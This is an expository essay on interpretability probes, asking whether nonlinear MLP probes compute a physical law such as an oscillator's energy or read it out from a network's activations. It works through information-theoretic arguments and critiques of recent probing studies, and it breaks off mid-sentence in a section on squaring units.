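# Nonlinear probes that compute a physical law instead of reading it out

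## What a probe is and why energy is a hard case for it

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the internal activity of a larger neural network. If a probe can predict the grammatical class of a word or the speed of a ball, researchers usually conclude that the network holds that information. The conclusion becomes doubtful when the probe can do its own calculations. The energy of a moving body follows from its position and velocity by a short formula, and a probe with a little flexibility can learn that formula. If such a probe predicts energy correctly, either the network or the probe may have computed it.

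### Representations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's list. The representation at a layer is the vector of its activations, as a function of the network's input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, writes f for the original network, f_l(x) for its representation of the input x at layer l, and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to the property of interest. The network f first learns its own task on its own data, for instance predicting where a ball will be a moment later. The probe g then learns from a second dataset that pairs inputs with known values of the property.

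During that second round the network is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the name "probes" to simple classifiers that they attached to every layer of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. They blocked the training signal from flowing from the probe back into the network, so that measuring the network could not alter it. Unlike a thermometer, which comes already calibrated, a probe has parameters that must be learned from examples of the right answer.

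To train a probe for a physical quantity, a researcher runs the frozen network on N inputs and records the activation vector hᵢ for each, along with the true value yᵢ from the simulator or measuring equipment. The researcher then searches for the probe parameters that minimize the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) fit their probes of fluid and orbital models this way in *The Observer Effect in World Models*.

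A linear probe predicts with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

ŷ = w·h + b

An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer the formula is

ŷ = w₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ acts on each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU function, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit therefore forms a weighted sum and bends it at one point, and the last step adds the bent pieces together. Enough of them will trace a curve such as z² closely. The two probes also differ greatly in size: on a representation of 64 activations a linear probe has 65 parameters, while an MLP probe with 128 hidden units has 8,449.

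### Scoring on held-out data

With thousands of parameters a probe may simply memorise its training examples. Alain and Bengio point out that very large models can fit even random labels, and that probe measurements would mean nothing in such a case. Researchers therefore score a probe on held-out data, examples that played no part in the fitting. For quantities that vary continuously the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts:

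R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the true values. Suppose three held-out states have energies 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 2, so R² is 0.99. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. A probe that always predicts the mean gets 0, and a worse one can score below 0 (see the documentation for scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a standard routine for computing R²).

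### The oscillator and the pendulum

The state of a physical system is the set of positions and velocities that fix how it will evolve. Take a mass on a spring, in units where the mass and the (angular) frequency both equal one. Its state is the pair (x, v), position and velocity, and it moves according to ẋ = v and v̇ = −x, where the dot means the rate of change over time. Its energy is

E = (x² + v²)/2

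A pendulum of unit mass and length needs an angle θ, measured from the hanging position, and an angular velocity ω. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, who study when learned models of physical systems make use of energy, take its motion as θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −g sin θ, with g the strength of gravity, and its energy as

H = ω²/2 − g cos θ

A pendulum hanging at rest has H = −g, and one balanced exactly upright has H = g. The oscillator's formula also applies to an electrical circuit made of a coil and a capacitor, where charge and current take the places of position and velocity, and the energy is again a sum of two squares.

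Energy is conserved in both systems, meaning it stays constant along any one trajectory. For the oscillator, the rate of change of E is xẋ + vv̇ = xv − vx = 0. For the pendulum, it is ωω̇ + g sin θ · θ̇, and the two terms cancel in the same way. On a plot of v against x, the oscillator moves around a circle of radius √(2E). The state determines the energy, but every point on this circle has the same energy, so the energy alone does not determine where the mass is or which way it is moving.

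Because energy is conserved, E never varies along a single trajectory, so the denominator of R² is zero and the score has no finite value. By default, scikit-learn replaces it with 1.0 if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 if they are not, so a probe that only outputs a constant could score 1.0 when tested on one trajectory. A fair test needs many trajectories with different energies, and each trajectory should be entirely in either the training data or the held-out data. Otherwise a probe could score well by memorising the energy that goes with some incidental detail of each trajectory. Studies of video models take similar precautions. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of how well video generators handle solid objects, splits its data by video, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses cross-validation that keeps related examples together.

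### Two imagined networks

Suppose that two networks predict the motion of the oscillator equally well. At the layer under study, network A has two activations, equal to x and v. Network B has those two and a third, equal to E. (In a larger network the energy need not have a neuron to itself. It could lie along a direction, a fixed weighted sum of many activations, and the argument would be the same.)

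A linear probe on network B reaches an R² of 1 by putting a weight of one on the third activation and zero on the others. On network A, it can only form sums of the form ax + bv + c. If the states in the data lie evenly around the origin, then each state (x, v) is matched by an equally common state (−x, −v) with the same energy. The ax + bv term shifts the predictions for these two states by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the best linear probe predicts the mean energy for every state and has an R² of 0.

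An MLP probe of reasonable size, trained on enough examples, scores close to 1 on both networks. Both give it x and v as inputs, and its hidden units can combine to approximate the two squares. A researcher therefore can't use the score to tell the networks apart.

A probe reads out a quantity when it recovers something the network has already formed and adds no computation specific to that quantity, as the linear probe does on network B. A probe computes a quantity when it calculates it from other variables the network stores, as the MLP probe must do on network A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining the insides of networks, similarly distinguishes between a property "computable from" a representation and one "encoded in" it.

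The two networks contain the same information in the technical sense, because x and v fully determine E. Network B's third activation adds no information, but it provides E already computed. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and the raw computer code of the image. The code contains more information, but only the photograph helps a person standing in front of the lion.

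Liao and Cao built something close to network A. Their pendulum model has a bottleneck layer only two numbers wide, and a linear probe for energy there reached an R² of about 0.003. They take this to mean that the layer stores the state and not the energy. They also compare two networks that differ much as A and B do. Both model a wave on a grid of points, whose energy is again a sum of squares. The linear probe reached an R² of 0.13 in the network trained to predict the wave's next state and 0.99 in the one trained on an energy-related target.

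The definitions of reading out and computing still need work, even in these toy cases. The MLP probe on network B has access to the finished energy E but may still square x and v, so the presence of E in the network does not guarantee that a given probe reads it out. Intermediate networks are also hard to classify. One might hold x² and v² in separate activations, so that a linear probe needs only to add them and halve the result. The network has then done the squaring and the probe the sum, and it is not obvious which of them computed the energy. Another network might store the amplitude of the swing, √(2E). A linear probe would recover the energy only approximately, while an MLP probe would need to apply a nonlinear function to one stored number, which seems a much smaller step than computing the energy from position and velocity.

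Probes also compute their targets themselves outside thought experiments. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares linear probes with 128-unit-wide MLP probes on PatchTST, a network that forecasts series of measurements. PatchTST first cuts the series into patches of 16 values and passes each patch through a linear map that, on most of the datasets, loses no information. For three targets that are formulas applied to the raw values, including the variance and a "difference energy", the MLP probes had already reached their ceiling after this first step, while linear probes improved only deeper in the network. The paper attributes this to the MLP probe's ability to undo the linear map and apply the formula itself.

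### Where the worry came from

Doubts of this kind first arose in research on language. Belinkov traces the method to 2015 studies in which researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next few years, researchers took good scores as a sign of a representation's quality or of how readable its information was, often without defining those terms. But in a 2018 study that Belinkov quotes, Hupkes and colleagues were already warning that a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use.

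Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or just that the probe has learned the task. Later work took up the question in this form. They observed that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. Their remedy was to test how well the same probe learns made-up labels. Their main concern was memorisation, since a probe that can identify a word can memorise the class that usually goes with it. A probe for energy only needs to learn a formula with two terms, which is simpler than memorising cases. The formula also works on held-out states, so held-out scoring, the standard guard against memorising, does not protect against this.

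The same question arises in 2026 studies of physics models, which often cite Hewitt and Liang directly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats their warning in a discussion that extends to scientific models of proteins and cells, and Internò and colleagues give it as a reason to prefer linear probes. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) supports that preference with an experiment on models of molecules and materials. It first subtracts from the representations everything that a linear fit can predict from chemical composition, then probes what remains for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe got an R² of about −0.003, close to the expected zero. A nonlinear probe built from decision trees got between 0.68 and 0.95, because the subtraction left nonlinear traces of composition that the trees could use to reconstruct the mass.

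Other groups still use nonlinear probes, but cautiously. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses both kinds because a linear probe can miss what a network stores in another form, but notes that how to interpret an MLP score depends more on the probe's capacity. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) deliberately keeps its probes weak, so that accuracy reflects the representation and not the probe's own learning. A linear map was enough to find the position of a moving dot in a representation of 512 numbers, but a pendulum model with a very small representation needed a probe with nonlinear features. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result for a pendulum model that compresses its data to two numbers. Those numbers appear to be curved functions of the angle, and a modest MLP probe recovers the angle better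 than a simpler probe does. The angle is part of the state, so a researcher who used only linear probes could wrongly conclude that such a model had lost it.

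## Why a flexible probe recovers energy from any representation that keeps the state

An MLP probe gives the same score on networks A and B, the two imagined oscillator models. The score depends little on the details of those networks, because the probe gives the same score on every state-preserving representation, meaning one in which no two states share the same activations.

### The argument

Write s for a state, such as the pair (x, v), and h(s) for the activations that the network produces from it.

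1. The representation is one-to-one on the states in the data. An inverse function h⁻¹ therefore exists, which takes the activations back to the state.
2. Energy is a function of the state. It is then also a function of the activations: apply h⁻¹ first and the energy formula second. In symbols, E = (E∘h⁻¹)(h), where ∘ means "applied after".
3. If E∘h⁻¹ is continuous on a compact (closed and bounded) set of activations, a large enough MLP approximates it as closely as one likes.
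4. A large enough MLP probe can therefore score close to 1 on energy, whatever the network itself computed.

Premise 3 is the universal approximation theorem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) cites George Cybenko's 1989 version, which requires only one hidden layer, though that layer may need a very large number of units. The continuity condition is usually easy to meet. Weighted sums and ReLUs are continuous, and if h is continuous and one-to-one on a compact set of states, then h⁻¹ is also continuous by a standard result in topology. If the probe's error never exceeds ε, its mean squared error is at most ε² and its R² is at least 1 − ε²/Var(E), so a close approximation guarantees a high score.

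The same premises imply that a flexible probe would also score highly on quantities other than energy, such as x³ − 7v or the position of the mass ten seconds later.

A similar problem affects causal abstraction, a method that matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching functions can be arbitrarily powerful.

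### The oscillator worked through

Suppose x and v are independent standard normal variables. Angle brackets denote averages. The odd moments vanish by symmetry, so ⟨x⟩ = ⟨x³⟩ = 0, while ⟨x²⟩ = 1 and ⟨x⁴⟩ = 3. The energy E = (x² + v²)/2 has mean 1. The variances of x² and v² are both 3 − 1 = 2, so the variance of E is (2 + 2)/4 = 1.

The best linear probe on (x, v) depends on how x and v covary with the energy:

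Cov(x, E) = (⟨x³⟩ + ⟨x⟩⟨v²⟩)/2 = 0

The covariance of v with E is zero for the same reason, so both weights are zero. The probe then predicts 1 for every state, and R² = 0. A linear probe given x² and v² instead reproduces the energy exactly with weights of one half, so R² = 1.

An MLP probe has to compute the squares itself, which takes few hidden units. Two ReLU units form the absolute value, since |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). A probe with four hidden units can thus predict energy from |x| + |v|, and the best such prediction has an R² of about 0.88. With more units, the probe can approximate each square more closely with straight pieces. Between −3 and 3, where 99.7% of the values of each variable lie, thirty pieces stay within 0.01 of the square. Sixty hidden units, thirty for each variable, therefore give the energy to within 0.01 on that range, for an R² above 0.999, and commonly used probes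 have 128.

Smooth activation functions need even fewer units. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) shows that one hidden layer of 2ⁿ neurons can multiply n inputs to any accuracy. The method is to shrink the inputs until the terms of the activation function's Taylor series beyond the ones needed hardly matter, and then scale the result back up. For the square of a single number z, two hidden units and a constant are enough:

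z² ≈ [σ(εz) + σ(−εz) − 2σ(0)] / (ε²σ″(0))

where ε is small and σ″(0), the second derivative at zero, must not be zero.

A representation may also mix the two variables. If it stores h₁ = x and h₂ = x + v, the energy becomes h₁² − h₁h₂ + h₂²/2, which contains a product. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) builds products out of squares, using the identity uv = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2, so a probe that can compute squares can also compute products.

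### No layer adds information about the energy

Pimentel and colleagues put the argument in terms of information theory. The mutual information between a target Y and a representation R is

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The data-processing inequality states that no function c can increase this quantity:

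I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; c(R))

Each layer of a network is a function of the one before, so no layer can contain more information about the energy than the previous layer or the input. If a layer is a one-to-one function of the input, the input is also a function of that layer, so both contain the same amount of information about the energy. For this comparison, the energy should be rounded to some number of decimals, because the mutual information between an exact real-valued energy and an exact state is infinite.

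Pimentel and colleagues prove that the vectors of BERT, a language model, hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, assuming that BERT never gives two words in context the same vector. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false dichotomy, because mutual information does not distinguish the two. They advise researchers to use the best-performing probe available, since a weaker one only underestimates the information.

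They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. Similarly, a perfect energy probe on a layer that preserves the state measures how far the inputs determine the energy, which is a fact about the physics and the dataset.

### Counting only the information a probe can use

Most researchers want to say that network B has done something that network A has not. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that allows this. They fix a predictive family V, the set of models that an observer is able to use. Each model f takes an observation x and returns a probability distribution f[x] over the target. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best model in the family:

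H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of ⟨−log f[X](Y)⟩

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the models see no observation at all. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible model, V-information is ordinary mutual information, but a smaller family can give a very different value. Suppose V contains only models that predict a normal distribution with variance ½ and a mean that is a linear function of the observation (plus a constant). The penalty −log f[x](y) is then the squared error plus a constant, so the V-information is the variance of Y minus the mean squared error, which equals R² times the variance of Y. For the oscillator, the variance of E is 1, so the linear V-information about energy is 0 in (x, v) and 1 in (x², v²), the same two numbers as before.

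V-information can rise with depth because a layer may compute something that the probe family cannot. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it holds as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, but an ordinary reader gets almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. A layer that squares x and v similarly helps a linear probe, which cannot square them itself.

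Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A table that assigns a unique integer to every sentence has the same mutual information with grammar as BERT does, but the integers are less useful. They conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. They treat the family V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and they extend the measure to what a representation adds beyond a baseline.

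The reply works only if V is limited. If V is the set of MLPs with 128 hidden units, the V-information about energy is nearly the same in (x, v) as in (x², v²), and networks A and B are again indistinguishable. The result depends on the family of probes, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a restriction from symmetry. Under mild conditions, two networks with identical outputs and linear final layers have last hidden representations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should then stay the same under any such change of coordinates. If it must also have a fixed, finite number of coefficients that enter linearly, the only families left are the polynomials up to some degree. The oscillator's energy is a polynomial of degree 2. Degree-1 probes score 0 on network A and degree-2 probes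 score 1, so the result still depends on the degree, which the symmetry argument does not determine. Internò and colleagues instead require one set of linear weights for all time steps, because a probe whose weights varied with time might approximate the physics through its own capacity.

Many groups report scores from both linear and MLP probes. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the effects of actions, takes the linear score as a measure of how directly accessible a physical quantity is, and the MLP score as a sign that the information survives in a nonlinear form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction between usable and total information. This reading of the MLP score is sound for the quantities that *Fast LeWorldModel* probes, such as the location and angle of a block that the model learns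 to push, because they are parts of the state and no probe could recover them from a layer that had lost them. For energy, the reading is correct but less informative, because the information survives in every layer that keeps the state.

### When two states share the same activations

The argument's first premise, that the representation is one-to-one, can fail. Pimentel and colleagues defend their version by noting that there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share a vector. This defence does not apply to physical states, which also form a continuum. A continuous layer with fewer activations than the state has dimensions must map some different states to the same point. A ReLU layer can also return all zeros over a whole region of states.

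The premise that a representation keeps the state is less demanding than it looks, because a probe needs only the states in its own dataset to have distinct activations. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar restriction for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. It observes that transformers are not strictly invertible, because several of their operations send different inputs to the same output, but it treats all of these operations as invertible on the inputs they actually receive.

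Whether a large video model keeps the state has to be tested. *RigidBench* recovered object positions strongly at all layers and noise levels of Wan, a video generator. Linear probes recovered velocity and angular velocity only weakly, and the occasional velocity signals that nonlinear probes found did not persist. If the velocity is missing, no probe can calculate kinetic energy from that representation. The weak scores may also mean that the velocity is there in a form the probes could not extract.

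Keeping the whole state is sufficient but not necessary for a flexible probe to recover the energy. It is enough that states with different energies never share activations. For example, a representation that stores |x| and |v| loses both signs, so up to four states share each set of activations, but the probe still recovers the energy perfectly because those states have the same energy. The probe can also recover the energy from a representation that stores only the amplitude √(2E), even though this loses the position of the mass. A perfect energy score from a nonlinear probe is therefore evidence only that states with different energies have different activations, not that the network kept the state.

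### When the state in the data does not fix the energy

The second premise, that energy is a function of the state, holds for a mass and spring of known strength. For a mass m and a spring constant k the energy is

E = (mv² + kx²)/2

and if m and k vary from one trajectory to the next, the pair (x, v) no longer fixes it. Watching the motion helps only in part. A free oscillator's motion reveals the ratio k/m, which sets its frequency, but an oscillator with m = k = 1 moves exactly like one with m = k = 2 and has half the energy. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of the two, with x and v distributed as before. The best possible prediction from the state uses the average mass of 1.5, and its R² is 0.82. Many researchers would call that a high score, although the representation holds no trace of the mass. Only a probe that beat 0.82 by a clear margin would show that the network had learned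 something about the masses from its input.

Many inputs, such as a single photograph, show positions but not velocities. The best prediction of the oscillator's energy from x alone is (x² + 1)/2, which has an R² of 0.5. Two photographs taken a time Δ apart normally determine the velocity, since the later position is x cos Δ + v sin Δ, so the argument also applies to a pair of positions. This fails if Δ is a multiple of half the period, where sin Δ = 0. With real video, the probe would also have to find the object among the pixels, which is much harder than squaring two numbers. If energy is hard to predict from the pixels but easy to predict from a later layer, the network has probably done something useful, though it may only have located the object and computed its speed.

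Noise also lowers the best possible R² for energy. If x and v reach the representation with independent noise of variance 0.1 added to each, the maximum falls to 1/1.1², or about 0.83. In such cases, a score below 1 doesn't indicate whether the network can calculate energy.

### When the function is too hard to learn

The approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable MLP exists, but not that a researcher will find it with the data at hand. For instance, a good encryption scheme is one-to-one, yet no probe of realistic size will learn to undo it from examples. A more ordinary case is a layer that multiplies the velocity v by 0.001. To undo this, a probe must multiply by 1,000, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights (a common precaution against overfitting) may ignore the velocity.

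The probe only has to compute the combined function E∘h⁻¹, which can be simple even when the inverse h⁻¹ is practically impossible to compute. Suppose each state of a frictionless double pendulum (one pendulum hung from the end of another) is represented by the state it will reach several minutes later. This representation is one-to-one because the motion can run backwards, but the motion is also chaotic, so the slightest error in the later state ruins any attempt to recover the earlier one. Energy is conserved, though, so a probe can compute it by applying the ordinary formula to the later state.

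The amount of training data can change a probe's score a great deal. *PhyLatent* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict the consequences of actions, trained the same kind of linear probe on a fixed representation from an earlier model, LeWM, and varied only the amount of probe data. R² for the physical state rose from 0.268 with 1% of the training examples to 0.744 with all of them. For probes trained on limited data, Xu and colleagues bound the gap between estimated and true V-information. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples and can be wider for richer families of probes.

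Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about a word's grammatical class as fastText's, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. The gap was largest in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty about grammatical class. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to training probes on finite data and take it as a reason to define ease of extraction properly.

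### What a failed probe can reveal

Because a flexible probe succeeds so easily, its failure is more informative than its success. If a well-trained nonlinear probe can't predict a quantity that the input determines, the representation has either lost the necessary information or holds it in a form that is hard to extract.

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, report a failure of this kind in models that process images. Their dataset, TC-Bench, pairs infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024 with measures of each storm's strength, chiefly the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They froze a range of general-purpose vision models and trained probes to predict the pressure, putting all the images of each storm in either the training set or the test set. They also balanced the numbers of moderate storms (980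 hPa and above) and intense ones (below 980 hPa). Linear probes did worse on the intense storms in every model.

Two nonlinear probes were tried on DINOv3-base to check whether the linear probes were too weak. Among the models trained on still images, DINOv3-base had done best in the linear test. Errors are in standard deviations of pressure.

| Probe on DINOv3-base | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
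|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| Small transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |

The gap remained with both. Yao and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on the images, and its average error on intense storms was 0.4, so the images do contain information about the pressure of intense storms. Among storms of similar pressure, the effective number of directions in which DINOv3's activations vary was about 60% lower for intense storms. They conclude that the model represents physically different storms in nearly the same way.

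The evidence that pressure information is lost is good but not conclusive. The ResNet's errors were divided by the standard deviation in its own test set and the probes' errors by the standard deviation in the whole dataset, so 0.4 and 0.473 are not strictly comparable. The transformer probe did worse than the MLP on intense storms, which suggests that some of the error comes from fitting the probe. V-JEPA2, a model trained on video, reached 0.334 on intense storms with only a linear probe, though it also did better on moderate ones, at 0.235. The problem is therefore less severe in some frozen models than in others, and DINOv3 may still contain the pressure in a form that is hard to extract.

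### Testing whether the input is still there

Another approach tests the first premise directly by training a second probe to recover the input. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, do this for networks that estimate uncertain quantities. Earlier work had decoded the correct posterior (the probability of each possible answer given the evidence) from such networks and concluded that they represent probabilities. Kalburge and Lengyel call this inference the "readout fallacy", because a sufficiently expressive decoder can calculate the posterior from any layer that still encodes the input, just as an MLP probe can calculate energy from the state.

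Their test, the functional information bottleneck, is therefore that the posterior should be decodable from the hidden layer and the raw input should not. In one task the network received the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons and had to estimate the single stimulus that drove both. Kalburge and Lengyel trained one nonlinear probe to recover the posterior from the network's 200 hidden units and another to reconstruct the input. For comparison they built a "copycat" network, which passes its input straight to the hidden layer, and a benchmark whose hidden layer encodes only the posterior.

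In most conditions the trained networks resembled the copycat. Both the posterior and the input could be decoded from them, the input about as fully as from a plain copy. The networks had rearranged their inputs to suit the task but kept information irrelevant to the answer. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, compressed their inputs somewhat when they had to track a moving quantity from noisy measurements. They still kept much more than the optimal method would, and their posteriors were harder to decode than the copycat's. This remained true when the hidden layer shrank from 13 units to 5.

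For the oscillator, the test would use the energy probe alongside a probe for x and v. If energy could be decoded but the state could not, the energy probe could hardly have calculated energy from the full state, though it might have used part of the state, such as |x| and |v|. The double pendulum is another exception, because energy is easy to compute from the later state even though the earlier state can't be recovered.

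The opposite result, in which both are decodable, is much harder to interpret. A network that predicts motion has to keep the state, so its layers will usually fail a test that requires the state to be absent. Network B fails for this reason, even though its third activation contains the computed energy. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for such cases with a weaker standard, under which a layer may keep its input as long as a linear probe can decode the quantity of interest.

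## Linear probes: the case for them and how they can compute too

Many researchers avoid this problem by using linear probes, which cannot square their inputs. A linear probe for energy therefore fails when given only an oscillator's position and velocity. If it succeeds on some layer of a network trained on such data, the network must have done at least part of the nonlinear computation before that layer.

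Each unit in the network's next layer also starts with a weighted sum, w·h + b, and then applies a nonlinear function to it, so a single unit could pick up whatever a linear probe recovers. An MLP probe may find something that the network would need further layers to extract. Lee and Kondor add that a linear probe is hard to confuse with a large network that solves the task by itself. A linear probe is also easy to fit, because a computer can find the lowest squared error by solving a set of linear equations. A poor score therefore does not come from a failure to find the best fit.

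The case for linear probes depends on the target being nonlinear in what the network stores. Liao and Cao therefore separate nonlinear conserved quantities, such as energy and angular momentum, from linear ones. For example, the total momentum of their model wave is the sum of the velocities at all grid points, so a linear probe can compute it from any layer that holds a plain copy of the velocities.

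A linear probe can also approximate a nonlinear law if the law is nearly linear over the range of the data. Suppose a ball always moves to the right, at speeds spread evenly between 1 and 2. Over that range v² is nearly linear in v, and a linear probe given only v predicts the kinetic energy with an R² of 0.993. An oscillator avoids this problem if the data cover whole cycles, because its velocity changes sign every half cycle.

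### A linear readout for fluids and orbits

Internò and colleagues build a test of physics models, the Non-Invasive Physical Probe (PhyIP), on linear probes. They train networks only to predict the next state of a simulation, freeze them, and fit

ŝ(t+1) = W h(t) + b

where s is a physical quantity and the same W and b must serve for every time step. They then test the probe on simulations whose parameters, such as the cooling rate of a gas, lie outside the training range.

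They support the method with a bound on the probe's error. Let Φ be the formula that gives the quantity from the state x, and Δs the change in the quantity over one step of length Δt. Then

⟨|W\*h − Δs|²⟩ ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε is the network's own prediction error. K is the curvature of Φ, the fastest rate at which its slope changes between states. It is 0 for momentum. For the oscillator's energy the slope at (x, v) is (x, v) itself, so K is 1.

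The derivation uses linear approximations for two nonlinear functions. It replaces Φ with its local slope, and it replaces the part of the network that turns h into a predicted change of state with a linear map J. A fixed probe cannot use a different slope for each state, so W\* uses the average slope, and the curvature term accounts for the error from averaging.

For the oscillator, the average of (x, v) is zero, so W\* is zero and the probe predicts that the energy will not change. This is correct, because energy is conserved, but it gives no information about how much energy there is. The experiments concern the value of a quantity, not its change, so the bound does not cover them. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the error can be small even when ε or K is large.

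In the fluid experiments, the target was the total internal energy of a gas, roughly its heat content. One system was a two-dimensional turbulent layer, and another was the three-dimensional outer envelope of a red supergiant star. Internò and colleagues also probed a transformer trained on planetary orbits for the gravitational force on the planet. The correlations below are between predicted and true values outside the training range, for the fluid network that predicted best and for the orbit model.

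| Probe | 2D turbulent layer | Red supergiant | Orbits (force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on activations | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MLP, on activations | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Linear, refitted at each time step | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Linear, on raw inputs | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Internò and colleagues conclude that the networks hold the physics in linear form and that more flexible methods add nothing, but the average percentage errors are less clear-cut. In the turbulent layer, the error was 36.9% for the linear probe and 37.2% for the MLP probe. In the orbits, the MLP probe did slightly better, with an error of 22.5% against the linear probe's 24.5%. An MLP probe can closely imitate a linear one, so its lower correlations probably come from poor extrapolation, not a lack of information.

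All the networks failed on a third fluid system, an exploding supernova. The linear probe was off by about 140% on average. When Internò and colleagues retrained the whole network on the energy task, the error fell to 18%, which they take as a false sign of competence. Their case against retraining is strong, since retraining changes the network being studied. It applies less well to MLP probes on frozen activations, because the MLP probe also failed here, with an error of 125.5%.

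They also claim that PhyIP succeeds only when the network predicts the dynamics well. But for the red supergiant, the energy probes were less accurate on the networks that predicted better. A standard U-Net (a type of image-processing network) had a prediction error of 0.09, and the energy probe on it was off by 25.6%. Two networks of another type had prediction errors of 0.05 and 0.04, and the energy probes on them were off by more than 90%.

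### The energy that was already in the input

The internal energy of the turbulent layer follows the ideal gas law. Its density is P/(γ − 1), where P is the pressure and γ = 5/3, so the total is

E = 1.5 ∫ P dV

Pressure is one of the four fields in the network's input. The target is therefore a weighted sum of input values, which has zero curvature, so a linear probe would succeed even on a network that only copied its input.

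The low score on raw inputs doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two linear probes had different designs. On activations, Internò and colleagues applied one small set of weights at every grid point and added up the results, which builds the integral into the probe. On raw inputs, they used an ordinary regression with a separate weight for each of 65,536 numbers (four fields on a 128-by-128 grid), fitted on only nine simulations. If the raw-input probe had also shared its weights across grid points, it would have needed only four weights and a constant. A weight of 1.5 on pressure and zero on the other fields gives the current energy exactly, and the next step's energy almost exactly if the gas cools little in one step. The gap between 0.83 and 0.32 therefore reflects the design of the probes at least as much as anything the network learned.

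Internò and colleagues also searched for a simple formula that reproduces the probe's predictions. For the turbulent layer they found E ≈ 1.48 P, with a constant within 2% of the true one. But a probe that followed this formula would be off by about 1%, and the actual probe is off by 37% outside the training range, so the formula can only loosely describe its predictions there.

For the red supergiant, the search returned 1.45 P + 0.42 ρv_r², where ρ is density and v_r is the velocity along the star's radius. The paper interprets the second term as a correction for kinetic energy and notes that it has the right units, but this was to be expected because the search penalised formulas with wrong units. Internal energy also excludes kinetic energy by definition, so the term is odd evidence that the activations contain internal energy, though it may mean that they contain something nonlinear.

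The orbit experiment is a better test, because gravity varies with distance as 1/r². Even so, a linear function of recent positions can approximate the planet's acceleration. For positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ at equal intervals Δt, the acceleration is approximately (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/Δt², and multiplying it by the planet's mass gives the force. A linear baseline that sees several past positions is therefore much harder to beat than one that sees only the current position.

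### Three squaring units are enough

Even when the target is truly nonlinear, a linear probe can combine nonlinear pieces that the network formed for other reasons, or for no reason at all. Take a layer with three units, each of which squares a weighted sum of position and velocity with weights that nobody has trained:

uₖ = (aₖx + bₖv)² = aₖ²x² + 2aₖbₖ xv + bₖ²v²

Each unit is a mixture of x², xv and v². To recover these three terms, one has to invert the matrix with rows (aₖ², 2aₖbₖ, bₖ²). Apart from its sign, the determinant of this matrix is

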